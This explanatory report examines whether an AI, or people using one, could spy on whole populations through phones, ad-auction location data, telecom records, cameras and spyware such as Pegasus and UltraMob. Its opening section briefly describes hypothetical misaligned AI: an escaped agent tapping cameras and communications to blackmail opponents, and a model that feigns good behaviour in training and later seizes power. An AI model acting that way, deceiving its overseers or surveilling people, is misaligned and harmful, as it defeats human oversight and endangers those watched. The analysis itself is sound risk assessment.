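# Could an AI Spy on People Through Their Phones and Homes and Harm Them at Scale?

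## The question and the five claims it rests on

A phone has a microphone, cameras and a location sensor, and it stores its owner's messages, photographs and passwords. Smart speakers, doorbell cameras and televisions put similar sensors in the home. Governments, companies and criminals already collect information through these devices. Advances in artificial intelligence could allow an AI system, or people using one, to watch very large numbers of individuals at once and use the information to harm them.

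People close to the technology have given very different impressions of the danger. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, and then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A footnote limits this worry to a country whose AI is the most powerful in the world, so that nobody else can defend against it. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which describes new defences in the iPhone 17, stated that there had never been a "successful, widespread malware attack against iPhone" (malware is hostile software). Both statements could be true, since Apple was describing the past and Amodei was describing an AI more powerful than any that existed at the time.

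The question needs more than a yes or no because the answer depends on how many people are watched, whether they are also harmed, and who is watching. Spies have been breaking into the phones of selected journalists since before chatbots existed. Doing the same to everyone in a country is a different task, and harming all those people afterwards is another.

### Who is watching, and how many people

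A government starts with the most advantages. It can order telephone companies to hand over records, it has police to act on them, and it often has little need to hide. But it has lacked the staff to watch everybody. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall, with AI, in the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance at scale.

Criminals have no such powers and mostly want money. They need a way in that costs less than it earns, and a way to turn stolen information into payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 independent experts, says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It also records AI being used for fraud and blackmail, though there is little systematic data on how often this happens.

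The remaining actor is an AI system pursuing its own ends. Researchers use "loss of control" for the general case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an escaped AI agent "infiltrating camera feeds or private communications to blackmail or manipulate opposition". The case for this actor rests on theory far more than the cases for the other two. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the main reasoned accounts of how control could be lost. In one of them, from 2022, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a model that behaves well in training to win trust and deployment, and later seizes power. Such a system might not have to break into anything at first, because people would have given it access. The *International AI Safety Report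 2026* judged that systems of its time were not capable of causing loss of control, but its evidence stops in December 2025, and systems have improved a great deal since.

The number of people matters as much as the actor. Hundreds might be the reporters and activists who annoy one government. Millions might be the population of a country or the users of a popular app. Billions would be most of the world's phone owners.

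Surveillance of hundreds of people is usually targeted, meaning that the watcher chooses individuals and generally watches them in great depth. For example, a man might secretly install a tracking app on his wife's phone. Amnesty's Security Lab's *What is targeted surveillance?* defines the practice as the use of technology to spy on specific people. Mass surveillance collects information on a whole population without choosing targets first, as when a city records the number plate of every car that enters. The definition in Privacy International's *Mass surveillance* stresses that the watcher gathers data on large or indefinite numbers of people whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing.

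The two kinds of watching can overlap. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights points out in *Surveillance by intelligence services* that an intelligence agency may define its target only after it has collected and filtered the data. Similarly, a shop that films every customer and searches the recordings a month later for one face has done both kinds of watching. This matters for feasibility because an actor who can store everything does not need to know in advance who will be of interest.

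### The argument in five premises

The claim that an AI could spy on a population and harm it breaks down into five smaller claims:

1. **Access.** The actor can get at people's devices, or at data about them.
2. **Reach.** It can do so for very many people.
3. **Understanding.** It can make sense of what it collects.
4. **Harm.** It can turn that knowledge into injury, loss or coercion.
5. **Evasion.** It can do all this before others detect and stop it.

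Writers tend to argue for some of these claims and assume the rest. Amodei's sentence about breaking into any computer covers access, reach and understanding. The security technologist Bruce Schneier is concerned mainly with understanding. In *AI and Spying*, he separates surveillance, which reveals what people do, from spying, which reveals what they say, and argues that the need for human listeners has always limited mass spying. Evasion is prominent in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a superintelligent AI. As Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* summarises it, such a system could hack software across the world and would avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop.

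The claim requires all five premises to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and that the five were independent. The chance of all five being true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. But they are unlikely to be independent. An AI that is very good at finding software flaws is probably also good at summarising conversations, so one advance can make several premises more likely. Multiplying the separate probabilities will then give too low a figure.

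### What counts as access

An attacker can spy on someone without controlling their whole phone. It may have only records, such as a phone company's log of which masts a handset has used, or the location data that circulates in the advertising trade. It may instead have access to an account. Anyone with the password to a person's online photo backup can look through the pictures without going near the phone. App permissions also give access. For example, a torch app that has permission to read the contact list can copy it.

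An attacker can get into a phone simply by tricking its owner into installing an app, as a case from Italy shows. Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (2026) analyses spyware that reached Italian users through phishing, which uses messages or pages to trick people into acting against their own interest. Some of the web addresses included the names of mobile operators such as TIM and Vodafone. The iPhone version posed as a support app and stayed in Apple's App Store for six months, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026).

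Full control of a phone reveals the most about its owner. Gaining control of a device, or of data on it, without the owner's permission is called device compromise. It doesn't always take technical skill. A flatmate who watches someone type their PIN and later uses it to read their messages has compromised that phone.

Remote attackers generally need a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that they can use, like a back door lock that opens with any key. The official US definitions, which the standards agency NIST collects in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, also include weak procedures, such as a help desk resetting a password for any caller who knows the account holder's birthday. According to IEEE, the engineers' association, a flaw causes harm only if someone is capable of using it and has a path to reach it. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the flaw, like trying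 the wrong key in the back door and walking in.

Vulnerabilities differ in how long they stay useful. A zero-day is one that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual count of zero-days, includes only flaws that attackers used before a fix was public. The team found 90 in 2025, including 15 in mobile operating systems. The count is a minimum because it omits flaws that attackers used without anyone noticing. For the first time, the team traced more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, the firms that sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups.

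An n-day is a vulnerability that the maker has fixed but that remains on devices without the update. Someone who has put off an update for three months is exposed to n-days.

Some attacks also require the victim to make a mistake, such as tapping a link, but a zero-click attack requires no action from the victim. 9to5Mac describes one that used WhatsApp against about 90 journalists and other members of civil society, who only had to receive the message for the attack to work.

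### What changes between ninety people and a population

The WhatsApp attack shows that a small operation needs few resources. The attacker needed one working method and a list of about ninety people. A handful of staff could read the stolen messages, and a single embarrassing one may be enough to threaten its author. Amnesty's Security Lab lists blackmail, smear campaigns, intimidation and threats of violence among the abuses that can follow from spyware attacks on women. The operation also needs to stay secret only long enough to copy the data. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, detected this attack, but an attacker can keep whatever it copied before being detected.

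Every premise is harder to satisfy when the target is a whole population, starting with reach. Apple's engineers describe spyware that relies on exploit chains, which use several exploits in sequence, each to get past one layer of protection. These chains cost millions of dollars, and the buyers aim them at very few people. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but one reason buyers don't use it on everyone is that each use risks revealing the flaw to the maker, whose repair then protects every customer who installs it.

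Part of this constraint doesn't apply to old exploits, because their owners have less to lose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces one collection of 23 iPhone exploits through three successive users during 2025. A customer of a surveillance company used it in highly targeted operations. Suspected Russian spies then placed it on Ukrainian websites, and finally a criminal group operating from China put it on many fake financial sites. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024, but the criminals were still exploiting it near the end of 2025. The collection does not work on the latest iPhone software.

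The security firm iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones and similar Apple devices, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). Apple's statement about widespread attacks therefore needs a qualification that it did not need when it was published. The qualification should be limited, because *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (Underhill, 2026) puts the number of compromised iPhones in the thousands, far more than ninety but far fewer than the population of a country.

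The number of devices that contact a spyware company's systems does not measure how many the company controls. *Exposing AdFection* (The Citizen Lab, 2026) made public a campaign whose adverts directed millions of devices to contact such a company's systems, but the known infections reported in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) are those of at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists.

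The number of analysts limits how many people's conversations can be understood. Suppose one analyst can follow the conversations of ten people. Nine analysts could cover ninety targets, but a country of 50 million would need five million analysts. Schneier expects AI to remove this limit, because a program that summarises and sorts conversations can run in millions of copies. He concedes that such programs miss things and make mistakes, but adds that human listeners do too.

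Some harms, such as theft, do not require understanding people well. The criminals who used Coruna had software that searched phones for phrases such as "bank account" and for the recovery words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet. Coercion takes more work, because to frighten a million people into obedience, somebody or something must write the threats, judge the replies and punish those who disobey. Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how much they can repress people because they need humans to carry out orders, and humans sometimes refuse.

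The more phones an operation spies on, the harder it is to keep hidden. Let *p* be the chance that spying on any one phone exposes the operation, and treat the phones as independent. The chance of staying hidden across *n* phones is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in ten thousand, an operation against 100 phones has a 99 per cent chance of staying hidden. The chance falls to 37 per cent for 10,000 phones and practically zero for a million. The value of *p* is invented, and real phones are not independent, since experts examine a reporter's phone far more often than a shopkeeper's. But a secret operation against a whole population would still need a very small chance of exposure per phone, or it would have to finish before anyone could respond.

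A government watching its own citizens can ignore most of that calculation, because people who live under cameras generally know about them. Its obstacles are courts, elections and officials who will not cooperate. Amodei worries that AI tools need so few people to operate that a democratic government could use them to get around those safeguards.

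## What can be learned about people without hacking them

The easiest way to get information about people is to use data that already leaves their phones. Phones send data to advertisers, app makers, mobile networks and online storage services throughout the day. Someone who wants to watch a population can buy this data, obtain it by legal order or steal it from the companies that hold it, without breaking into people's phones.

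### How an advertising auction works

Most websites and apps sell their advertising space through real-time bidding, an automatic auction that sends data about the viewer to many bidders. The digital rights group EFF (2026) describes the steps, which together take a fraction of a second:

1. Someone opens a page or app that has space for an advert, and the page or app asks an advertising company to fill it.
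2. The advertising company puts what it knows about the viewer into a message called a bid request. This can include GPS coordinates, the type of phone, the app in use, likely interests and the phone's advertising ID, a unique code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps.
3. The company sends the bid request to as many as thousands of potential advertisers.
4. Each advertiser compares the request with any profile it already has of that person and decides whether to bid.
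5. The highest bidder's advert appears on the screen.

A company that loses an advertising auction receives the same bid request as the winner and can keep the data. Suppose a woman opens a weather app in the waiting room of a cancer clinic. One company pays to show her an advert, while the others pay nothing but can still record that her phone was at the clinic at 10.14 on Tuesday morning. If the same advertising ID appears at a house across town that night, they can add the house to the record.

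Anyone who poses as an advertiser can collect data this way. TrendAI's *Invasive Ads* documents an entity that abused the bidding process to profile people in conflict zones and sanctioned countries. The same auctions can deliver spyware, as in the Al Jazeera case, but tracking where people go does not require it.

The auctions also largely satisfy the second premise, reach. They process hundreds of billions of bids and sales a day, according to Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026). Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) states that the auctions broadcast an average European's data a few hundred times a day.

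### What data brokers sell, and to whom

Data brokers collect personal data and sell it. Some take it from ad auctions. Others pay app makers to include a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that sends data back to the broker. An SDK can potentially read anything its host app can read, including the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which bid requests do not contain.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, found that the broker Mobilewalla had collected data on more than a billion people. EFF says about 60 per cent of that data came from auctions. Brokers that rely on SDKs usually have data on fewer people. One such broker claimed to collect data from 40 million phones through 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps.

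Other companies make the records searchable. The US company Penlink sells governments a tool called Webloc that covers up to 500 million devices, according to contract and sales documents that Citizen Lab analysed. A user can draw a boundary on a map and list the phones inside it, or see up to three years of one phone's movements. One sample screen showed a man in Abu Dhabi with 141 apps on his phone. Over five days, Webloc had received 81 GPS positions for him and located him another 110 times from nearby Wi-Fi networks.

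Penlink disputes parts of this account. It told Citizen Lab that Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers, and that Penlink's suppliers obtain users' consent. Citizen Lab could not verify either statement, but its own description of Webloc is based largely on documents from 2021 to 2023, so the product may have changed since then.

Webloc's customers include the US immigration agency ICE, Hungary's domestic intelligence service and the police in El Salvador. A Bloomberg investigation later found buyers in the UK, Germany, Saudi Arabia and several other countries, as Mackay reported in *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (2026).

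US agencies have started to acknowledge these purchases. In *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, Cox (2026) revealed an internal document about a pilot project from 2019 to 2021, in which the border agency CBP admitted using location data from the advertising industry. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators under oath that the bureau buys commercially available information (FedScoop, 2026). This reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023 (The Washington Times, 2026). Political pressure can end such contracts. The federal firearms agency, ATF, cancelled one for a phone-tracking tool after lawmakers objected, as ABC News reported in *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026).

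Private individuals and groups can get the data too. Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo*, traced a colleague's past movements using two weeks of free data from a US broker, according to CPJ's *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026). Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* notes that anti-abortion groups have bought location data to target visitors to Planned Parenthood clinics.

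Criminals may be able to steal location data instead of buying it. In January 2025 hackers claimed to have broken into Gravy Analytics, a large location data broker, and TechCrunch reported that the sample they released contained more than 30 million location points. The leaked files referred to thousands of apps, including Tinder, Candy Crush and pregnancy trackers. According to EFF, several of the developers said they had never heard of Gravy Analytics. An app's maker may therefore be unable to tell its users who has their data.

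### From an advertising ID to a name

Deanonymization means working out which real person is behind an account, identifier or record. Location data often makes this easy, even for advertising IDs, which the advertising industry has long called anonymous because they do not contain a name. If a phone is at one house at night and at a primary school on weekdays, it probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house. Police in Tucson, Arizona, used Webloc to find the flat and workplace of a man and his partner, according to an internal report that Citizen Lab describes.

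In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how little information it takes to single someone out. They analysed fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. Each point in the records gave the hour and the mast the phone had used. The team picked points at random from one person's records and checked whether anyone else's records contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of people, and two were enough for more than half.

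A rough calculation shows why so few points are enough. Suppose one person in a thousand is near a particular mast in a particular hour. If people moved independently, only one in a million would match two points, and one in a trillion would match four. In practice, some people remain hard to tell apart because their movements overlap, as they may when neighbours work in the same office.

Making the data less precise protects people only a little. The team found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution, so records ten times coarser would keep about 79 per cent (10⁻⁰·¹) of their uniqueness.

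A watcher who has singled out a person's record still needs an outside fact, such as a home address or a dated holiday photograph, to learn the person's name. Companies often have such facts already. The FTC has stated that many businesses link advertising IDs to names, addresses and phone numbers.

Some actors can link advertising IDs to people themselves. Citizen Lab found one, which it named Dark Cartographer, using software from Discover-Tech, the company that placed the spyware adverts. According to Smalley, Dark Cartographer exploited weaknesses in mobile carriers to tie advertising IDs to phone numbers. Citizen Lab concluded that this helped to deanonymize people on a mass scale. With a phone number, the actor can call, text or look up the person behind a trail of locations. AI can also deanonymize people from their writing, but these methods do not depend on AI.

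### What phone companies know

A mobile phone has to stay in contact with nearby masts so that calls can reach it. Its network can therefore record roughly where it is, even if the owner has refused every app permission. Phone companies also record who called or texted whom, when and for how long. In the United States, mast records locate a phone about 101 times a day on average, to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

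Police usually get these records through a legal order, but phone companies have also sold access to them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the US communications regulator, which had tried to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, as Techdirt reported.

Outsiders can also exploit the connections between phone networks. Phone companies exchange messages so that a German phone, for example, works in Spain, and some of these messages are requests for a subscriber's location. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* (2026) describes two surveillance vendors that exploited the global phone system for long-running espionage. In one campaign, a vendor tried to track a company executive through several 3G and 4G networks.

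Hackers can learn far more by breaking into a phone company. One example is the campaign attributed to Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers tied to China had compromised several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records. They said the hackers had also obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. By the end of that year the White House had counted nine affected US companies.

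Salt Typhoon could reach customers' records by breaking into phone carriers, without getting past the defences of each customer's phone. One break-in at a carrier can expose the records of everyone who uses it, so the effort per person can be tiny. But the hackers are known to have obtained the content of communications for far fewer people than those whose records they could reach.

### Cameras in public places

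Cameras can record people who leave their phones at home. Police forces, city governments, shops and landlords hold the footage. Number-plate readers turn footage into a searchable list of vehicles, times and places, and some companies let police search many owners' cameras at once. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 plate-reading cameras across the United States for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said officers were worried about her safety.

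Hackers can reach many cameras through one supplier. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a group had broken into the security camera company Verkada and gained access to about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals, schools and prisons.

Camera networks still leave large gaps. They cover only the places where someone has installed a camera, and a number plate identifies a car's registered keeper, who may not be the driver. Identifying a passer-by requires face recognition software and an existing photograph of them for comparison.

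### What cloud services hold

Online accounts contain much of what the other sources lack, including emails, photographs, documents and phone backups. The provider can usually read this material unless end-to-end encryption keeps the keys only on users' devices. Governments can demand the material and hackers can steal it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft disclosed that hackers based in China had got into email accounts at about 25 organisations.

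Google's Location History shows how much location data one provider can hold. More than 500 million people had switched it on, and it recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. US police began using geofence warrants, which order a company to provide data on every phone near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

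In July 2025 Google moved Location History data from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Google's storage change closed off a source of data on hundreds of millions of people before the court ruled.

### Gaps and errors

Location data from apps is incomplete because many people refuse to share it. In 2021, when Apple made apps ask permission to use the advertising ID, 96 per cent of US users refused, according to EFF. Without GPS data, brokers often use a phone's internet address, which may reveal only the city.

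Disabling a phone's advertising ID does not always prevent tracking. *Re-identification of Mobile Devices Using Real-Time Bidding Advertising Networks* (Sung, Huang and colleagues, 2020) showed that advertisers could store their own identifiers in an app's storage and use them to link a phone's records after its owner had disabled the ID.

Much of the data is also wrong or old. Citizen Lab notes that the industry admits a lot of location data is inaccurate. The documents on Webloc describe updates every four to 24 hours, which is often enough to find someone's home but not to follow them down a street.

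Even accurate location and call records contain little or nothing of what people say. A phone at a cancer clinic could belong to a patient, a nurse or a delivery driver. Call records can show that a man spoke to a journalist for forty minutes, but he may have been leaking secrets or, if the journalist is his sister, discussing family matters.

These errors matter less to someone watching a single person. Citizen Lab observes that it makes no difference to targeted surveillance if 90 per cent of the data is flawed, as long as the target's device is in it. An analyst can check one person's record against other evidence. But a program that draws conclusions about 50 million people, with an error rate of 1 per cent, will be wrong about 500,000 of them. Those errors would hamper a careful police force more than a government willing to punish innocent people.

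### The law on demanding data and buying it

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police investigating a crime generally need a judge's warrant to conduct one. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that obtaining a week or more of a person's phone-mast records was a search. *Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, extended this to shorter periods and to location data held by technology companies. Google had given three names to police investigating a bank robbery. The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable.

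The ruling does not settle what police may do with cameras. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, point out that the court distinguished phone tracking from an older case about following a car on public roads. They doubt this distinction will hold, because cameras outside a clinic can reveal almost as much as tracking a phone inside it.

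People outside the United States have less protection from US intelligence agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the agencies require US communications and cloud providers to hand over foreigners' calls, emails and other messages. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress had not renewed it by early December, and members disagree about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' data.

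Whether the government can avoid the warrant requirement by buying data is disputed. According to *End-Running Warrants*, federal agencies have taken the view that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant for data that is on sale. The argument is that an officer who buys location records is doing only what any advertiser could do, and that the seller hands them over voluntarily. ICE adds that the records it buys contain advertising IDs, not phone numbers.

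Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, argues that the Constitution protects much of this data. ICE's point about advertising IDs is weak because companies can easily link the IDs to names. Laperruque and Ringrose think that *Chatrie* strengthens the case against purchases. The court held that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways, so it would be odd if the government could remove that privacy by paying a broker. But *Chatrie* concerned data that police had compelled a company to provide, and the court did not rule on purchases. A legal challenge to purchases could take years, partly because agencies keep them secret.

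Lawmakers could settle the matter sooner. In 2025 Montana became the first state to ban its government from buying sensitive data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. A federal bill with a similar aim passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but did not pass the Senate. Supporters tried again during the 2026 debate over Section 702, but their reforms did not become law, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*.

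European Union law is stricter on paper. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), location records linked to an advertising ID are personal data. A company that collects them to show adverts cannot simply sell them for surveillance, because the law ties the use of data to the purpose it was collected for. Citizen Lab considers it unlikely that anyone in the supply chain could rely on users' consent. A separate directive covers police use of personal data, and national laws largely govern intelligence agencies.

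Data protection rules are difficult to enforce when governments will not disclose what they buy. Citizen Lab sent 96 information requests about Webloc to European and British bodies, and many refused or did not reply. In the UK, whose rules are similar to the EU's, 39 police forces would neither confirm nor deny holding information about it.

The EU also limits what governments can make companies store. In 2020 its Court of Justice ruled that governments cannot routinely require phone companies to keep everyone's call and location records, although they may do so for a limited time when national security is under serious threat. Such limits can also hinder criminals and foreign spies, who ignore rules on access, because they cannot steal records a company has already deleted.

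## How a phone is taken over and what the attacker then gets

To read someone's messages or listen to the room they are in, rather than just collect location trails and call records, a watcher usually has to get into the phone itself or an account linked to it.

### Why a phone is hard to control from outside

On a traditional desktop computer, a program can generally read every file its user can. A phone instead runs each app in a sandbox, a separate compartment with its own storage, and the app must ask the operating system for anything outside it. For example, a game cannot open WhatsApp's message database, and it needs the owner's permission to use the microphone.

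The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these compartments. Apps reach the phone's memory, storage and sensors only by sending requests to it. Anyone who controls the kernel can ignore the sandbox, so phone makers give the kernel extra protection, such as the memory defences in the iPhone 17.

Code signing limits which programs can run on a phone. A digital signature shows who issued a program and that nobody has altered it since. An iPhone runs only apps with a signature that Apple accepts. Android is more permissive, because developers can issue their own signatures and owners can install apps from outside Google's store.

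A signature does not prove that the signer is honest. Google's *Spyware vendor targets users in Italy and Kazakhstan* describes a spyware app signed with a valid certificate from a company in Apple's programme for businesses that make apps for their own staff. The certificate let the app run on any iPhone without going through the App Store, but the sandbox still restricted it like any App Store app.

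### What an exploit chain has to achieve

An attacker seldom gets through all these layers with one flaw. As SecurityWeek notes, better defences have made it increasingly difficult to attack a phone with a single zero-day. Taking full control from a distance usually requires a chain, in which each exploit has a different aim:

1. Run code in one app. The attacker often starts with an app that handles material from strangers, such as a browser or a messaging app. Success reveals roughly what that app can see.
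2. Leave the app's compartment. The attacker can now reach parts of the phone that the app could not.
3. Control the kernel. This opens every app's data and all the sensors.
4. Survive a restart. The attacker arranges for the spyware to load again when the phone does.

Some attackers don't try to make their spyware survive a restart. A restart clears the phone's working memory, along with any spyware that exists only there, but an attacker with a zero-click exploit may be able to infect the phone again.

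A chain is fragile because the phone's maker can break it by fixing any one of the flaws. If a chain uses four flaws, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being fixed in a given month, the chain has about a one-in-three chance of breaking that month. The attacker then has to replace the fixed flaw with another or look for phones without the update.

Several attackers can use the same exploit chain while it still works. DarkSword, an iPhone chain that included several zero-days, is a recent example. According to *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, several spyware vendors and suspected state attackers had used it since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

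### The ladder of access

The table sets out five levels of access, from the least demanding to the most.

| Access | What becomes visible | Main cost | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App permissions | Whatever the owner allows, such as location, contacts, photos, microphone or camera | Making a believable app and persuading people to install it | Withdrawing the permission or deleting the app |
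| Stolen login session | One account, such as email or social media messages | Malware on one of the person's devices, or a fake login page | Signing out on all devices, or the session expiring |
| Cloud account | Stored emails, photos and backups, and often the phone's location | The password, and usually a way past a second login check | Changing the password and removing unknown devices |
| Full control of the phone | Location, messages in every app, microphone and camera | An exploit chain or a spyware licence, often costing millions | A restart or an update, unless the attacker can get back in |
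| Control that survives a restart | The same, for longer | A further exploit | Reinstalling the system or replacing the phone |

### UltraMob and the use of permissions

The Italian spyware UltraMob got most of what it collected from iPhones by asking users for permission. Its App Store app, MySupport, claimed to check mobile coverage and call quality. *Spyware From an Italian Surveillance Firm Sat on Apple’s App Store* (Torpey, 2026) describes an "audio test" that played numbers for the user to repeat, which gave the app a reason to request microphone access. Tools for removing duplicate contacts and pictures gave it a reason to request access to those too. Once active, the spyware could record the room while the phone was locked, track the phone's location continuously, and copy contacts, photos and videos.

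MySupport began spying only after the user downloaded it, ran a shortcut (a small automated routine) and entered an activation code, which the operators probably sent by phone or text. The researchers at Osservatorio Nessuno believe the code was meant to stop the spyware from starting on the phones of people who were not targets. The app was therefore a tool for targeted surveillance, even though anyone in Italy could download it. It had fewer than 5,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News, and nobody has identified a victim.

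The sandbox also limited MySupport, which for most of its time in the store could record its user's voice but not read their WhatsApp messages. The last version, released on 30 September 2026, added a publicly known exploit that could escape the sandbox and get into WhatsApp's database. Apple had fixed the flaw it used in August, so the exploit worked only on phones without the update.

The Android version was more powerful, but it never appeared in Google's store, so victims had to install it from phishing pages. Besides the pages posing as mobile operators, one imitated the medical records page of an orthopaedic hospital and another offered gift cards as prizes. The app abused Android's accessibility services, which let apps read the screen and press buttons on behalf of people with disabilities. It needed no exploit to record calls and copy live chats from WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook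 Messenger.

Apple says it reviews every app and every update, but eleven versions of MySupport reached the App Store between April and September. Osservatorio Nessuno contacted Apple on 1 October, and Apple removed the app six days later. Apple said it rejected more than 22,000 submissions with hidden features in 2025. Reviewing apps is hard because many lawful ones also collect a lot of data. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty International, quoted in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *For months, malware stayed on Apple’s App Store*, sees no very clear line between the data some of those apps gather and the data a spyware operator wants.

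Osservatorio Nessuno attributes UltraMob to Robco, a little-known Italian company, and calls it low-cost spyware. *Inside Italy’s low-cost spyware economy*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes SIO's competing spyware, Spyrtacus, which also abuses accessibility services and has been in use for years. EDRi links the trade to very high demand from Italian prosecutors. Tricking people one at a time may be good enough for a police force with a list of suspects.

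### Stolen sessions and cloud accounts

When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in their browser so that they do not have to type their password again on every page. An attacker who copies the cookie can pose as them until the session ends. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* (2025) describes Windows spyware made by the Israeli company Candiru that uses stolen cookies to impersonate victims on Facebook, Gmail and the Russian social network VK.

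An attacker can read someone's email by infecting their laptop instead of their phone. This is often easier, since most laptops let their owners run programs from almost any source.

An attacker with the password to a person's main Apple or Google account can get into much more than a single session would allow, and may also see where the phone is now. UltraMob's Android version could steal cloud credentials, which might keep working after the victim deleted the app. But access to a cloud account does not let the attacker switch on the phone's microphone or camera, and the account contains only what the phone has uploaded.

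### Pegasus in Serbia

Pegasus is the best-known example of mercenary spyware, which companies sell mainly to governments. Its maker, the Israeli company NSO Group, says it sells to government agencies to fight serious crime and terrorism. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (October 2026) concluded with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade.

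Đokić had supported student protests that began after a railway station canopy collapsed in November 2024, killing 16 people. The authorities were already putting pressure on him. *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) reports that police raided his offices in March 2026 and took computers and servers. *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Serbian authorities have denied being behind earlier spyware attacks and did not immediately comment on this one. Traces of Pegasus on a phone show which product the attacker used, but not always which customer was using it.

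Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) explains that after an infection of this kind, the operator can do anything on the phone that the owner can do, including viewing notes, pictures and encrypted messages. The operator can also secretly turn on the microphone and camera, so a phone on the table during a meeting can record everyone in the room, including people who left their own phones at home.

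The attacker infected the student's phone in December 2025 or January 2026 through a zero-click exploit against iMessage. The student found out only because Apple sent a warning. Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If so, the phone was probably running software at least eight months old, and the attacker did not need a zero-day. Updating the phone or turning on Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting for people at high risk, might have prevented the infection.

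Other Pegasus attacks work only if the victim makes a mistake, such as opening a malicious link. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) describes two journalists who received messages on the Viber app with links that led to a Pegasus web address. They grew suspicious and contacted Amnesty's Security Lab.

The number of known targets is small. Smalley reports that investigators had found at least 15 people in Serbia targeted with advanced spyware in 2026. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group that worked on the cases, called this the country's biggest wave of spyware surveillance so far, according to CyberScoop's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026). There are probably more victims, since investigators examine only the phones that people bring to them. But even several hundred would be a tiny share of Serbia's more than six million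 people.

Infecting a few phones can still affect many other people. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Rektor Beogradskog univerziteta objavio da mu je na telefonu pronađen špijunski softver* reported that Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, called the spyware on his phone another attempt at intimidation, meant to prevent criticism and public action. Students who hear that their rector's phone was infected may speak more carefully, whether or not anyone is listening to them.

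### Why encrypted messages are still exposed

WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so the phone company, the app's maker and anyone tapping the line see only scrambled messages.

But the phone must turn each message back into ordinary words so the recipient can read it. Spyware that controls the phone can copy those words from the screen or from storage without breaking the encryption. It can also copy a reply as the owner types it, before the phone scrambles it.

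This also means people depend on the security of everyone they write to. Suppose a civil servant takes every precaution when sending documents to a journalist over Signal. If the journalist's phone has Pegasus on it, the spyware's operator can read both sides of the conversation.

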